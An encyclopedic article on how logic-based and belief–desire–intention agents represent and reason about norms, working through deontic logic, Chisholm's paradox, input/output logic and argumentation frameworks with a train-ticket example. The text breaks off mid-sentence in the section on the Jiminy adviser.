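# Norms in logic-based and belief–desire–intention agents, and how agents recognise norms by observing others

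## Norms, regularities and the agents that must follow them

A norm is a standard for what the members of a group must, must not or may do. For example, guests should thank their hosts, and train passengers must carry a ticket. People sometimes break these norms, but the norms still hold. Philosophers, lawyers and sociologists have long studied norms among people. Since the early 1990s, computer scientists have also tried to build norms into software, mostly in multi-agent systems, where several programs or robots (the agents) each choose their own actions in a shared environment.

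Agents with separate aims interfere with each other, and they often need each other's help. Norms are one way to manage this. An agent may represent a norm explicitly and reason about it, or its designer may have built the norm into its goals and plans without stating it anywhere in the program. A few systems attempt the harder task of inferring a group's norms without being told them.

### What makes a pattern a norm

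In the encyclopedia article *Norms*, Williams and Gibbs define a norm as a shared idea of desirable behaviour, as distinct from the average of what people actually do. They reject the sense "the norm" often has in everyday speech, which is what is usual. A regularity is a pattern in what agents do, whether or not anyone holds that they ought to do it.

Brushing one's teeth in the morning is the example of a regularity in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011). Nearly everyone does it, but nobody does it because they expect others to. Pay is different. An employee who expects salaries to follow seniority will not even ask for one that matches her education. (Parents may object that children *ought* to brush their teeth. If they are right, there is a norm here after all, and the brushing would look exactly the same.)

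A norm can also exist with hardly any matching regularity in behaviour. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported in 1972 that starving hunters among the Ik people went out alone, so that nobody would be there to claim a share of the catch. An observer counting acts of sharing would have found very few, yet the norm of sharing was the reason for the solitary hunting, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. A regularity is therefore fairly weak evidence of a norm, which is a problem for any agent that must infer norms from behaviour alone.

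Psychologists use "norm" for both beliefs about what most people do (descriptive norms) and beliefs about what people ought to do (injunctive norms). In *A Review of Norms and Normative Multiagent Systems*, Mahmoud, Ahmad and colleagues (2014) illustrate both with a formal meeting, where most people sit quietly and anyone who chats can expect frowns. They add that game theory researchers often count a behaviour as a norm once the majority has adopted it. Under that definition, a common habit such as tooth-brushing would also be a norm.

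A norm also differs from a one-off command. If a guard tells a passenger to take her bag off the seat, the command binds only her and ends once she has moved the bag. A norm against putting bags on seats in a crowded train binds everyone on board whenever the train is crowded. This generality shows in the parts that the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright required of a complete prescription. *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues, 2013) lists them as who is to act, what they are to do, in what circumstances, and with what force.

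### Obligation, prohibition and permission

A norm can express an obligation, a prohibition or a permission, which logicians call deontic notions. An obligation means that an agent must do something, a prohibition means that it must not, and a permission means that it may. An agent can violate both obligations and prohibitions, since a prohibition is an obligation not to do something, such as smoke.

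A permission does not constrain behaviour, because nobody violates it by leaving it unused. In *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues leave permissions out of their design for this reason. A permission can still matter when it interacts with another norm. For example, if small children may travel free, that permission exempts them from the obligation to hold a ticket.

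Permission to do something also differs from the power to do it. Andrighetto and colleagues illustrate this with a case from legal theory. A church forbids its priests to marry a couple of mixed religion unless both promise to raise their children in the faith. A priest who marries such a couple without the promise lacks permission and may face a penalty, but the marriage is valid because he has the legal power to perform it. If he were ill in bed, he would still have that power but lack the physical ability to use it. An agent that assumes forbidden actions are impossible or have no effect will therefore misjudge what others can do to it.

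### The ticket norm in ADICO form

Designers who want a program to handle a norm need a fixed way of writing it down. Many use a scheme from political science, which Crawford and Ostrom, in *A Grammar of Institutions*, published in 1995. Its name, ADICO, comes from its five parts: attributes, deontic, aim, condition and "or else". Winikoff and colleagues use it to write a norm about tickets on public transport. For a train it looks like this:

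| Part | What it fixes | The ticket norm |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | whom the norm binds | a passenger |
| Deontic | must, must not or may | must |
| Aim | the action or state in question | have a valid ticket |
| Condition | when or where the norm applies | when travelling by train |
| Or else | what follows a violation | pay a fine |

The aim here is a state, having a ticket. A passenger can reach it by buying a ticket at the station or by carrying a season ticket bought last month. An agent that knows only the norm still has to find out how to comply with it.

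The "or else" in the last row is usually another norm, as Winikoff and colleagues observe. For example, a passenger caught without a ticket must pay a fine. Logicians call this a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies only once somebody has violated another obligation. If the passenger also refuses to pay the fine, a further norm has to deal with the refusal. The chain of norms ends where somebody can impose the penalty by force.

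"Pay a fine" also leaves out the person who collects it. *The Institutional Grammar* (Siddiki, Brady and Frantz, 2023) describes a revised grammar in which an analyst can write the "or else" as a full statement with its own actor. In its example, the owners of wastewater plants must submit a maintenance plan, or else a government department will suspend the plant's licence. Written the same way, the ticket norm would need an inspector. Sanctions, the penalties that others impose on an agent for violating a norm, depend on some agent noticing the violation and acting on it.

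In Crawford and Ostrom's grammar, a statement with all five parts is a rule, one without the "or else" is a norm, and one that also lacks the deontic is a strategy. Watkins and Westphal (2015), in *People Don't Talk in Institutional Statements*, repeat Ostrom's examples of each. The rule is that villagers must not let their animals trample the irrigation channels, or else the owner pays a fine. The norm is that whoever uses the microwave must clean up the mess, and the strategy is that the person who placed a phone call rings back if the line drops. Crawford and Ostrom would not have called the ticket norm a norm, but Winikoff and colleagues do, and this wider usage is common in computer science.

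Filling in the table is easy for someone who already knows the norm. Watkins and Westphal found it much harder to start from what people say. They studied ten groups that restore oak woodland around Chicago, conducting 80 interviews and observing more than 50 meetings and workdays. They first tried to mark the relevant sentences in the transcripts, but this failed because people told anecdotes about how things get done, and the parts of a single norm were scattered within or across interviews. The researchers had to piece the statements together by hand, and on a first batch of interviews they agreed about 80 per cent of the time. Most artificial agents lack these researchers' training and their opportunity to question willing informants.

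### Open systems and laws that nobody can break

In a closed multi-agent system, one team writes all the agents and knows which ones will run. In an open system, agents written by different people with different purposes come and go. Mahmoud and colleagues also call a normative community open when nobody tells visiting agents the local norms and they must detect the norms themselves. A system that admits strangers but tells them its norms when they arrive may therefore be open in the first sense but not the second.

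In an early answer to the problem of many programmers, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1992) proposed in *On the Synthesis of Useful Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies* that designers agree on "social laws" in advance and build them into the model of what agents can do. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) developed the idea for mobile robots. They had in mind a project to fill a planned Stanford building with about a hundred robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. No single programmer could plan every robot's movements, and if the robots negotiated at every encounter, they might do little else. If every robot keeps to the right of the path, however, they avoid head-on collisions without negotiating.

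In their formal model, a constraint is a pair (*a*, *φ*), where *a* is an action and *φ* is a condition under which agents may not take it. A social law is a set of such constraints, with at most one for each action. A plan assigns an action to every state the agent might be in, and a legal plan never assigns a forbidden one. The designer chooses the states that agents will need to travel between. The law is useful if, for any two of these states, an agent has a legal plan guaranteed to take it from one to the other, whatever the other agents do within the law. A law that is too lax lets other agents block the plan, and one that is too strict may leave no legal plan. Finding a useful law is NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast in every case, but the designer has to solve the problem only once, before the robots start.

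Their robots move on a square grid. If the robots can sense nothing, a law can require them all to follow one winding circuit through every square. They never collide, but on a grid of 100 by 100, a robot must take 9,999 steps to reach the square just behind it. If each robot can perceive others one square away, a more elaborate law can set one-way lanes and give priority to whichever robot reaches a junction first. The robots can then plan routes close to the best available, as long as there are few of them for the size of the grid.

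The model has no account of disobedience. A function gives the possible outcomes of each action, and for a forbidden action it returns the empty set. No state of the world exists in which a robot has driven on the left, so the model cannot represent a fine for doing so or advice for the robot coming the other way. Shoham and Tennenholtz explicitly assumed that all agents obey, and they ended by asking how vulnerable such a society would be to rogue agents. Tennenholtz (1998) later addressed part of the problem with "stable" social laws, which a rational agent has no reason to break. Work on the original idea continues. In *Synthesizing Social Laws with ATL Conditions*, Galimullin and Kuijer use a logic of what groups of agents can bring about to allow much richer conditions on when an action is allowed.

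### Why designers want norms that agents can break

A railway can treat the ticket norm in the same way, by putting up a fence with a gate that opens only for a valid ticket. Andrighetto and colleagues use this example to show the limits of hard constraints, which can block a prohibited action but cannot make anyone perform an obligatory one. No barrier can make a buyer pay for goods after delivery. The buyer decides whether to pay, and others control only the consequences. A seller can hold back the goods until the money arrives, or refuse to deal with the buyer again. Most obligations between independent agents work like this, and an agent that does not mind the consequences will violate them.

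Rigid constraints also fail in cases that their designer did not foresee. Winikoff and colleagues recall that during the Covid lockdowns, some people went out despite the ban because they felt they had to see their families. Whether or not they were right, they could weigh the ban against other considerations. A ticket gate cannot do this, so it will stop a doctor without a ticket even when someone is ill on the platform.

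With hard constraints, Shoham and Tennenholtz could prove that their robots never collide, but no such proof is available once each robot may decide to ignore the law. Hard constraints therefore seem better where one owner controls every machine and a collision is expensive. The case for norms that can be broken is strongest in open systems, where the designer cannot inspect the other programs or list in advance the situations they will meet.

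### What an agent has to do with a norm

Three problems then arise for whoever builds the agent, and a design can solve one of them while leaving the others untouched.

One issue is how an agent represents a norm. It might store the ticket norm as a formula or as the five parts of the ADICO table. The norm might also exist only as a step in a plan ("buy ticket, then board"), so that the agent complies but has no explicit norm to examine or question. The keep-right robots comply in this last way.

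An agent must also decide whether to obey a norm. If it can break the ticket norm, it needs some way to compare the price of a ticket with the fine and the chance of meeting an inspector. Winikoff and colleagues want the agent to consider a loss of reputation too, or the public good that a fare helps to pay for.

The remaining problem is how the agent comes to know the norm. According to Winikoff and colleagues, the designers of most multi-agent systems state the norms explicitly and build them in, so the agents need no way to handle norms that emerge among themselves. A newcomer without these supplied norms sees people on the platform stop at a machine before they board, but it can't tell whether this is a norm or only a habit, like brushing one's teeth. Norm recognition is the task of working out whether such behaviour is a norm or a habit.

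Most classic agent designs are either logic-based or belief–desire–intention designs. A logic-based agent stores what it knows, including its norms, as formulas in a formal language. It decides what to do by drawing inferences from these formulas, sometimes in deontic logic, the logic of obligation, prohibition and permission.

A belief–desire–intention (BDI) agent chooses its actions based on what it believes, what it wants to bring about and what it has committed to doing. It usually selects from plans written by its designer, so it can follow a norm without explicitly representing it as a norm.

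## Norms written in deontic logic

Deontic logic separates what is the case from what ought to be the case, so it can represent violations, which Shoham and Tennenholtz's social laws cannot. For example, a program can store both the norm that passengers must buy a ticket and the fact that one passenger has not done so. In *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006) recommend representing norms in such a logic, partly because some agents will break norms and the system has to deal with them.

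In the best-known deontic logic, describing a passenger who doesn't buy a ticket and owes a fine is enough to produce a contradiction. Logicians have been proposing repairs since the 1960s.

### The standard system

Standard deontic logic adds one operator, O, to ordinary propositional logic. If *p* is a sentence, O*p* means "it is obligatory that *p*". Prohibition and permission need no operators of their own, because O and the sign ¬ ("not") are enough to define them:

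- *p* is forbidden if O¬*p*, that is, if *p* ought to be false.
- *p* is permitted if ¬O¬*p*, that is, if it is not the case that *p* ought to be false.

Two axioms do most of the work. The arrow → means "if … then".

- **K:** O(*p* → *q*) → (O*p* → O*q*). If it ought to be that *p* brings *q* with it, and *p* ought to be the case, then *q* ought to be the case too.
- **D:** O*p* → ¬O¬*p*. If *p* is obligatory, its opposite is not.

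A further rule makes every logical truth obligatory. Few logicians defend this rule on its merits, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), but it keeps the system within the normal modal logics, a well-studied family. The system has no axiom O*p* → *p*, because people do not always do what they ought to.

The usual interpretation relies on possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. Each world has a set of ideal worlds, in which everything obligatory at that world holds. O*p* is true at a world if *p* holds in all of its ideal worlds, and *p* is permitted if it holds in at least one. Axiom D amounts to assuming that every world has at least one ideal world. If *p* and ¬*p* were both obligatory, both would have to be true in that ideal world, which is impossible.

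One consequence of the axioms matters for everything below. If *p* logically implies *q*, then O*p* implies O*q*, because *q* holds wherever *p* does. Logicians call this principle inheritance, and it has an awkward side. "She buys a ticket" implies "she buys a ticket or forges one", so a passenger who ought to buy a ticket also ought to buy or forge one. A forger could then point out that she has met at least one of her obligations. (The Danish jurist Alf Ross made the same complaint in 1941, with a letter that somebody ought to post and burns instead.)

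The logician Alan Ross Anderson proposed a reading closer to the "or else" of the ticket norm. He introduced a constant *s*, meaning roughly that somebody is liable to a sanction, and defined O*p* as "necessarily, if not *p*, then *s*". Every theorem of the standard logic is still a theorem under this definition, so the standard logic's problems carry over.

The name "standard deontic logic" is now misleading. Parent avoids the word "standard" in a survey of the alternatives because it suggests that logicians still accept the system as the standard one.

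### Chisholm's puzzle on a train

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published four sentences about a man who ought to go and help his neighbours but doesn't. The ticket norm gives four sentences of the same form. Here *b* stands for "you buy a ticket" and *f* for "you pay the fine".

1. You ought to buy a ticket: O*b*
2. It ought to be that if you buy one, you pay no fine: O(*b* → ¬*f*)
3. If you do not buy one, you ought to pay the fine: ¬*b* → O*f*
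4. You do not buy one: ¬*b*

Nothing is odd about this situation, which must arise on trains every day. None of the sentences seems to follow from the others either, since a railway could have the first norm without the third. Yet the standard logic derives a contradiction from them in six steps:

5. O(*b* → ¬*f*) → (O*b* → O¬*f*), by axiom K
6. O*b* → O¬*f*, from 2 and 5
7. O¬*f*, from 1 and 6
8. O*f*, from 3 and 4
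9. O*f* → ¬O¬*f*, by axiom D
10. ¬O¬*f*, from 8 and 9, which contradicts 7

The two conditional norms have different forms in this version, with the O outside the whole conditional in sentence 2 and inside it in sentence 3. Giving both sentences the same form removes the contradiction, but then one of the four sentences becomes redundant.

Suppose we write sentence 3 as O(¬*b* → *f*). In propositional logic, a conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false. So *b* implies ¬*b* → *f*, and by inheritance O*b* implies O(¬*b* → *f*). The norm about fines therefore follows from the norm about tickets, even if the railway has never fined anyone. By the same reasoning, O*b* implies that it ought to be that passengers without a ticket receive a free lunch.

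Suppose instead that sentence 2 becomes *b* → O¬*f*. Its "if" part is false because, by sentence 4, you do not buy a ticket. The new sentence 2 therefore follows from sentence 4 alone, but so does *b* → O*f*, which means that people who buy tickets ought to pay fines.

### What an agent would do after the violation

An agent has boarded without a ticket and now meets an inspector. It consults its formulas to find out what it ought to do.

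With the original four sentences, the agent's stored knowledge is inconsistent. In classical logic every sentence follows from a contradiction, even unrelated ones, so the agent can prove both that it ought to pay and that it ought not to pay.

If the agent's designer has rewritten sentence 3 as O(¬*b* → *f*), the agent still derives O¬*f*, that it ought not to pay the fine, and cannot derive O*f*. On the possible-worlds reading, this is because the agent has bought a ticket and owes nothing in every ideal world. An agent whose own world is not ideal therefore cannot learn from the ideal worlds what it should do.

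Rewriting sentence 2 works better, because the agent then derives O*f* and not O¬*f*. But the agent still has O*b*, and the standard logic combines the two into O(*b* ∧ *f*), where ∧ means "and". This means that the agent ought both to buy a ticket and to pay the fine for not buying one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* calls this result the pragmatic oddity and counts it against several proposed repairs.

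Without axiom D, which rules out conflicting obligations, the four original sentences are consistent, but they then make everything obligatory. They still imply both O*f* and O¬*f*, which combine into O(*f* ∧ ¬*f*). A contradiction implies any sentence *q*, so inheritance gives O*q*. In terms of worlds, no world can satisfy both obligations, so there are no ideal worlds, and any sentence is trivially true in all of them.

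The same problem arises outside Chisholm's puzzle, because agents may face conflicting norms without having violated any. Suppose a railway requires passengers to show their tickets on a phone, but a sign in the quiet coach forbids taking phones out. In standard deontic logic, an agent that accepts both norms could then prove that it ought to do anything at all, including pull the emergency brake.

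Banning the combination of directly contradictory obligations does not prevent this. By inheritance, O*f* gives O(*f* ∨ *q*), where ∨ means "or". That obligation does not contradict O¬*f*, so the two combine into O((*f* ∨ *q*) ∧ ¬*f*), which again gives O*q*. Van der Torre and Tan block this by splitting a derivation into two phases. Obligations combine only in the first phase, and *f* can be weakened to *f* ∨ *q* only in the second, so O(*f* ∨ *q*) cannot combine with O¬*f*.

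Other logicians altogether give up combination, inheritance, or the classical principle that a contradiction implies everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that each of these changes may be too drastic. Suppose somebody with two conflicting appointments also ought to visit Tom, and ought to hand him a letter if she does. The conflict has nothing to do with Tom, yet in these weaker logics she cannot conclude that she ought to hand over the letter. More recent "adaptive" logics suspend a principle only for the obligations that conflict.

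Even where the standard logic gives sensible answers, computing them can be slow. Sun and Robaldo note in *On the Complexity of Input/Output Logic* that modal logic in general is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the input. In two closely related modal logics, testing for consistency is easier (NP-complete) if no operator is nested inside another, and the ticket sentences have no nested operators.

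### Three ways to write the same sentences

Almost everyone now accepts that sentences like the third one need something the standard logic lacks. The table shows the ticket sentences in the standard logic and in three replacements, with ⊤ standing for a condition that always holds.

| | Standard | Dyadic | Defeasible | Input/output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You ought to buy a ticket | O*b* | O(*b*/⊤) | *r*1: ⇒ O*b* | (⊤, *b*) |
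| If you buy one, no fine | O(*b* → ¬*f*) | O(¬*f*/*b*) | *r*2: *b* ⇒ O¬*f* | (*b*, ¬*f*) |
| If you do not, pay the fine | ¬*b* → O*f* | O(*f*/¬*b*) | *r*3: ¬*b* ⇒ O*f* | (¬*b*, *f*) |
| You do not buy one | ¬*b* | ¬*b* | fact: ¬*b* | input: ¬*b* |

In all three replacements the two conditional norms have the same form.

### Conditional obligation as a ranking of worlds

Dyadic deontic logic has a two-place operator, O(*q*/*p*), which means "given *p*, it is obligatory that *q*". The operator cannot be split into a separate "if" and "ought". In 1969 Bengt Hansson interpreted it using a ranking of worlds from better to worse, so that O(*q*/*p*) is true if *q* holds in all the best worlds among those where *p* holds.

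For the ticket norm, suppose that the worlds rank as follows, from best to worst:

1. You buy a ticket and pay no fine.
2. You buy no ticket and pay the fine.
3. You buy no ticket and pay no fine.
4. You buy a ticket and pay a fine anyway.

You buy a ticket in the best world overall, so the first sentence is true. You pay no fine in the best world with a ticket, but you do pay one in the best world without a ticket, so both conditional norms are true. All four sentences are therefore consistent. They are also independent. For instance, if the second and third worlds swapped places, the norm about fines would be false and the other sentences would still be true.

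This removes the inconsistency in Chisholm's puzzle but does not settle what the agent in front of the inspector should do. In the best world overall nobody pays a fine, so O(¬*f*/⊤) holds and the agent has an unconditional obligation not to pay. Its obligation to pay is only conditional, and having no ticket does not make that obligation unconditional.

Factual detachment, a rule that derives an actual obligation from a conditional one whenever the condition is true, would produce too many obligations. A passenger at the ticket machine who is not going to buy a ticket would already be obliged to pay the fine, although she could still buy one. James Forrester gave a more drastic example in 1984. If a man is going to kill his mother, he ought to do it gently, but it hardly follows that he ought to kill her gently when he could simply not kill her.

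Defenders of dyadic logic therefore often allow the step only when the condition can no longer change. Once the train has left and the agent has no way to get a ticket, it ought to pay. This seems right, but if "ought" now covers only the worlds still open to the agent, the obligation to have bought a ticket disappears, because none of those worlds contains a ticket bought before departure. To work out what it did wrong, an agent has to record when each obligation held.

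Dyadic logic also gives up the convenient inference that if passengers ought to buy a ticket, passengers with red suitcases ought to buy one too. The ranking does not guarantee this, because the best worlds with red suitcases might be ones without tickets. Adding the inference as a general law would not work, because the law would also turn O(*b*/⊤) into O(*b*/¬*b*), an obligation to buy a ticket given that you do not buy one, which no world could satisfy. A designer has to assume separately that suitcases make no difference.

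The ranking can be large, because *n* independent yes-or-no facts give 2ⁿ kinds of world. Thirty facts give more than a billion, so a practical program has to reason from the norms without listing all the worlds.

### Rules that can lose to other rules

Defeasible logic uses rules that hold by default. An agent accepts a conclusion if a rule supports it and every applicable rule for the opposite conclusion is overridden by a stronger one. The designer states which rules are stronger. *BIO Logical Agents* (Governatori and Rotolo, 2007) uses this kind of logic to describe agents with beliefs, intentions and obligations. It follows BOID, an agent architecture with a separate component for each of these.

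In the ticket example, *r*1 applies on every journey and yields O*b*. The agent has not bought a ticket, so *r*3 applies and yields O*f*. Whether *r*2 applies depends on the design. If a rule applies only when its condition is true, *r*2 does not apply, and the agent concludes O*f*. In some designs, however, a rule also applies when its condition is merely obligatory. Then *r*1 triggers *r*2, which yields O¬*f* and conflicts with *r*3. Without a priority between *r*2 and *r*3, the agent accepts neither conclusion. If the designer ranks *r*3 above *r*2, the agent concludes that it ought to pay the fine. The conflict does not affect conclusions about unrelated matters in either case.

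The main attraction of this approach is its speed. In basic defeasible logic with simple sentences, a program can compute every conclusion in time proportional to the size of the rule set. Governatori and Rotolo, however, examine a "social agent", whose obligations prevail over its intentions. For example, it pays a fine because it ought to, even though it intends to keep its money. They show that this kind of agent either needs more complex computation or has philosophical drawbacks.

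Priorities can also blur the difference between an obligation that somebody has violated and one that no longer applies. If small children travel free, a stronger rule for children defeats *r*1 and a four-year-old without a ticket has done nothing wrong, whereas an adult without a ticket has violated an obligation that still holds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this point against a similar repair by Daniel Bonevac, in which the obligation that follows from the ideal case gives way. In the train example, that is the obligation not to pay a fine, and the objection seems weaker there because few people would accuse a passenger who pays her fine of a second offence. It is more convincing in the encyclopedia's own example of a broken promise and an apology.

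Someone must also supply the priorities. A designer who knows the railway can easily rank *r*3 above *r*2, but an agent that learns the rules one at a time has no such ranking.

### Norms as a machine that turns facts into obligations

Many philosophers hold that people can comply with or violate a norm, but that the norm itself is neither true nor false. It is then unclear how one norm can follow from another, since logic usually concerns what must be true if something else is. *Input/Output Logics* (Makinson and van der Torre, 2000) therefore treats a norm as a pair (*a*, *x*), meaning that *x* is obligatory given *a*, rather than as a sentence. A set of such pairs takes facts as input and produces obligations as output.

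The simplest version computes its output as follows, where *G* is the set of norms, *A* is the set of facts, and Cn(*A*) is everything that follows from *A* in ordinary logic:

out₁(*G*, *A*) = Cn(*G*(Cn(*A*)))

The machine first derives what follows from the facts. It then takes the right-hand side of every pair in *G* whose left-hand side is among those consequences, and finally adds whatever follows from these obligations. Three other versions allow more inferences. One allows reasoning by cases, so that a norm for adults and the same norm for children together cover everyone. Another feeds its outputs back in as inputs, and the third does both.

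For the passenger without a ticket, the input is ¬*b*. It triggers (⊤, *b*) and (¬*b*, *f*), so the simplest machine outputs both *b* and *f*, which is the pragmatic oddity again. The version that feeds outputs back as inputs does worse, because it combines the output *b* with the fact ¬*b*, and everything follows from this contradiction.

Makinson and van der Torre remedy this by requiring the output to be consistent with the facts. Their method uses the largest sets of norms whose output meets this requirement. Any set that contains (⊤, *b*) outputs *b*, which contradicts the input ¬*b*, so this norm is excluded. The other two norms can stay, but only (¬*b*, *f*) applies. The output is therefore *f*, meaning that the passenger ought to pay the fine. This is the answer an agent facing the inspector needs, and obtaining it does not require ranking the norms.

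The same method stops the conflict in the quiet coach from producing unrelated obligations, such as one to pull the emergency brake. No set of norms with a consistent output includes both the norm to take the phone out and the norm to leave it in the bag, so there are two largest sets, one with each norm. A cautious agent accepts only obligations that appear in the output of every such set, so it accepts neither obligation about the phone. A credulous agent accepts any obligation that appears in at least one output, so it must choose between the two.

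Input/output logic also distinguishes two kinds of permission. If a railway has no rule about bicycles, they are permitted only in the sense that nothing forbids them, whereas a sign reading "bicycles welcome" permits them explicitly. The standard definition of permission covers only the first kind, which is usually all a newcomer can infer from never having seen anyone punished.

The computational complexity is moderate. For three of the four basic versions, Sun and Robaldo found that deciding whether one norm follows from others is coNP-complete, about as hard as checking that a propositional formula is true in every case. Ciabattoni and Rozplokhas (2023), in *Streamlining Input/Output Logics with Sequent Calculi*, proved the same for the fourth, which reuses outputs as inputs but does not allow reasoning by cases. They also showed how to translate each question into a propositional formula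 of manageable size, so that existing solvers can answer it. Searching for the largest consistent sets makes reasoning harder. Sun and Robaldo place most of the decision problems they study, across the whole family, within the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which is above coNP but, as far as anyone knows, below the PSPACE of modal logic.

However, the consistency requirement hides the violation. After the machine has discarded (⊤, *b*), its output contains the fine but not the obligation to buy a ticket. The agent has to compare this output with the unrestricted one to find out what it did wrong.

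Treating obligations as outputs has a more basic limitation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it is unclear how to place them inside larger sentences, such as "people believe that murder is wrong". An agent trying to work out a railway's norms would need sentences of this kind, such as "the inspector believes passengers ought to have a ticket". In the standard logic, a designer can write this by adding a belief operator and placing O*b* inside it, but a pair such as (⊤, *b*) is not a sentence, so the operator cannot apply to it.

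## Norms as arguments that attack one another

A passenger who disputes a fine usually accepts that people on trains must have tickets, but objects that the norm did not apply this time, perhaps because every ticket machine at the station was broken. The inspector may reply that she could have bought a ticket on her phone. Formal argumentation can compute the outcome of such an exchange. A program stores norms, facts and wishes as arguments, records which arguments attack which, and finds a set of arguments that it can accept together.

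### Arguments, attacks and the grounded extension

Phan Minh Dung set out the basic theory in 1995. An argumentation framework is a pair ⟨*Args*, *R*⟩, in which *Args* is a set of arguments and *R* lists the attacks between them. The content of an argument plays no part in the calculation, only the attacks do. A small version of the dispute has three arguments:

- *A*: travel free, because it saves money.
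- *B*: passengers must have a ticket. *B* attacks *A*.
- *C*: the ticket machines are broken, so the rule lapses. *C* attacks *B*.

A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks a member. It defends an argument if it attacks all of that argument's attackers. A conflict-free set that defends all its members is admissible, and an admissible set that leaves out nothing it defends is a complete extension. The grounded extension is the smallest complete extension. Every framework has exactly one, and a program can find it as follows:

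1. Accept every argument that has no remaining attackers.
2. Discard every argument that an accepted argument attacks.
3. Repeat until nothing changes.

If the machines work, *C* is absent and nothing attacks *B*, so the program accepts *B* and discards *A*. The grounded extension is {*B*}, and the passenger must buy a ticket. If the machines are broken, the program accepts *C* and discards *B*, which leaves *A* without attackers. *C* has reinstated *A*, and the grounded extension is {*A*, *C*}. The inspector can then argue that the railway's phone app sells tickets (*D*). *D* attacks *C*, so the program accepts *B* again and the grounded extension is {*B*, *D*}.

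Adding a fact can therefore overturn a conclusion, which never happens in classical logic. Accepting *A* is a weak result, though, because it means only that there is no surviving argument against free travel, just as a railway with no rule about bicycles does not forbid them.

When two arguments attack each other, like the two norms about phones in the quiet coach, neither is free of attackers, so the procedure accepts neither and the grounded extension is empty. Dung also defined preferred extensions, which are the largest admissible sets, and here there are two, one with each norm. As with the largest consistent sets in input/output logic, the designer can have the agent accept only what all the preferred extensions contain, or have it pick one extension.

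### Building the arguments from norms, facts and priorities

Nobody can both have a ticket and travel without one, so logically *A* should attack *B* as well. If we draw only the arrow from *B* to *A*, we have decided that the norm outranks the wish to save money. Structured argumentation makes such decisions explicit, because the program derives the attacks from the arguments' contents and from stated priorities.

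One version is assumption-based argumentation, which Čyras, Fan and colleagues describe in *Assumption-Based Argumentation*. The designer writes rules, marks some statements as assumptions, and names a contrary for each assumption. For the ticket norm, a rule could be "if you travel by train and the machines work, you must have a ticket", with "the machines work" as an assumption and "the machines are broken" as its contrary. Argument *B* depends on the assumption that the machines work. When the agent reads an out-of-order notice, it can derive the contrary, and this derivation is argument *C*.

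In *Preferences and Assumption-Based Argumentation for Conflict-Free Normative Agents*, Gaertner and Toni translated a kind of belief–desire–intention agent with norms into this form. They built arguments from the agent's beliefs, desires, intentions and norms, and used preferences to settle the conflicts between them. The preferences could be a complete ranking, a partial one, or the result of further rules, so a designer could write that norms outrank desires except in an emergency. Gaertner and Toni ran examples in CaSAPI, an existing argumentation program.

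Preferences can also be arguments. If *A* and *B* attack each other, the argument "the fine costs more than the ticket" can attack the attack from *A* on *B*, so that *B* prevails. Somebody can then dispute the preference, for example by pointing out that inspectors hardly ever board this line. This suits norms that depend on punishments and rewards, since agents can argue about the likely penalty too.

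Ranking individual norms does not yet rank arguments that combine several of them. Suppose a group of colleagues is subject to three norms, where a higher number means a higher priority:

- People on a business trip ought to travel as a group (priority 1).
- Every passenger ought to have their own ticket (priority 2).
- People who travel as a group ought not to buy separate tickets (priority 3).

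The norms about business trips and groups together support an argument against separate tickets. *A structured argumentation framework for detaching conditional obligations* (2016) uses the weakest-link principle, which gives an argument the strength of its lowest-ranked norm. This argument then has strength 1 and loses. Under the last-link principle, only the final norm counts, so the same argument has strength 3 and wins. Liao, Oren and colleagues (2017), in *Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation*, showed that each principle matches a different way of reasoning directly from a full ranking of norms. Weakest link, for example, matches an agent that keeps applying the strongest norm it can. The designer must therefore choose a principle as well as a ranking.

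A designer who has no ranking but knows some of the right conclusions can work backwards from them to possible rankings. *Preference Elicitation in Assumption-Based Argumentation* presents an algorithm that takes a desired set of conclusions and lists every set of preferences that would produce it. The list may be long, and the method does not help a designer who is unsure which conclusions are right.

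### Jiminy, an adviser with several stakeholders

*Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018) uses argumentation to combine the norms of several parties. A smart home, for example, has to follow the norms of the family living in it, the manufacturer and the legal system. It cannot consult them every time it acts, so the design gives each stakeholder an "avatar", a stored set of norms from which a program can build arguments.

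In their example, the house detects a teenager smoking marijuana in a place where this is illegal. It can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert the police as well. Five arguments bear on the choice:

- From the law: a minor smoking marijuana is illegal behaviour, and the police should hear of illegal behaviour.
- From the parents: it is bad behaviour, so the parents should know, and once they know, the police need not.
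- From the manufacturer: the company should do good to its customers, so it should not report them unless the law requires it.
- From the child: if the smoking is for a medical purpose, nobody may infer that it is illegal.
- From the sensors: the smoking is recreational.

The legal argument and the parents' argument have incompatible conclusions, so they attack, or "rebut", each other. The manufacturer's argument conflicts with the legal one in the same way. The child's argument "undercuts" the legal argument by blocking the step from smoking to illegality, while leaving intact the premise that there was smoking. The observation "undermines" the child's argument by contradicting its assumption of a medical purpose.

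Without the child's argument, there are two preferred extensions. Both contain the observation, but one also contains the legal argument, while the other contains the arguments of the parents and the manufacturer. To choose between them, Liao and colleagues attached values to the norms and ranked them from highest to lowest: legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good to consumers, health. Under a "democratic" comparison, the legal side wins because nothing on the other side ranks as high as legality, so the house calls the police. An "elitist" comparison looks at the lowest-ranked values and produces a tie, because health is the lowest-ranked value on both sides.

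Liao and colleagues assumed this ranking. If responsibility ranked above legality, the democratic comparison would lead the house not to call the police. The argumentation removes the child's excuse without any ranking of values, but the decision about calling the police depends on the ranking.

A later version relies less on rankings. Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Jiminy Advisor*, have the program check first whether the situation is ethically sensitive at all. If it is not, the machine follows its usual program. If all stakeholders' norms favour the same option, Jiminy recommends it. Otherwise there is a dilemma, and Jiminy tries three remedies in order:

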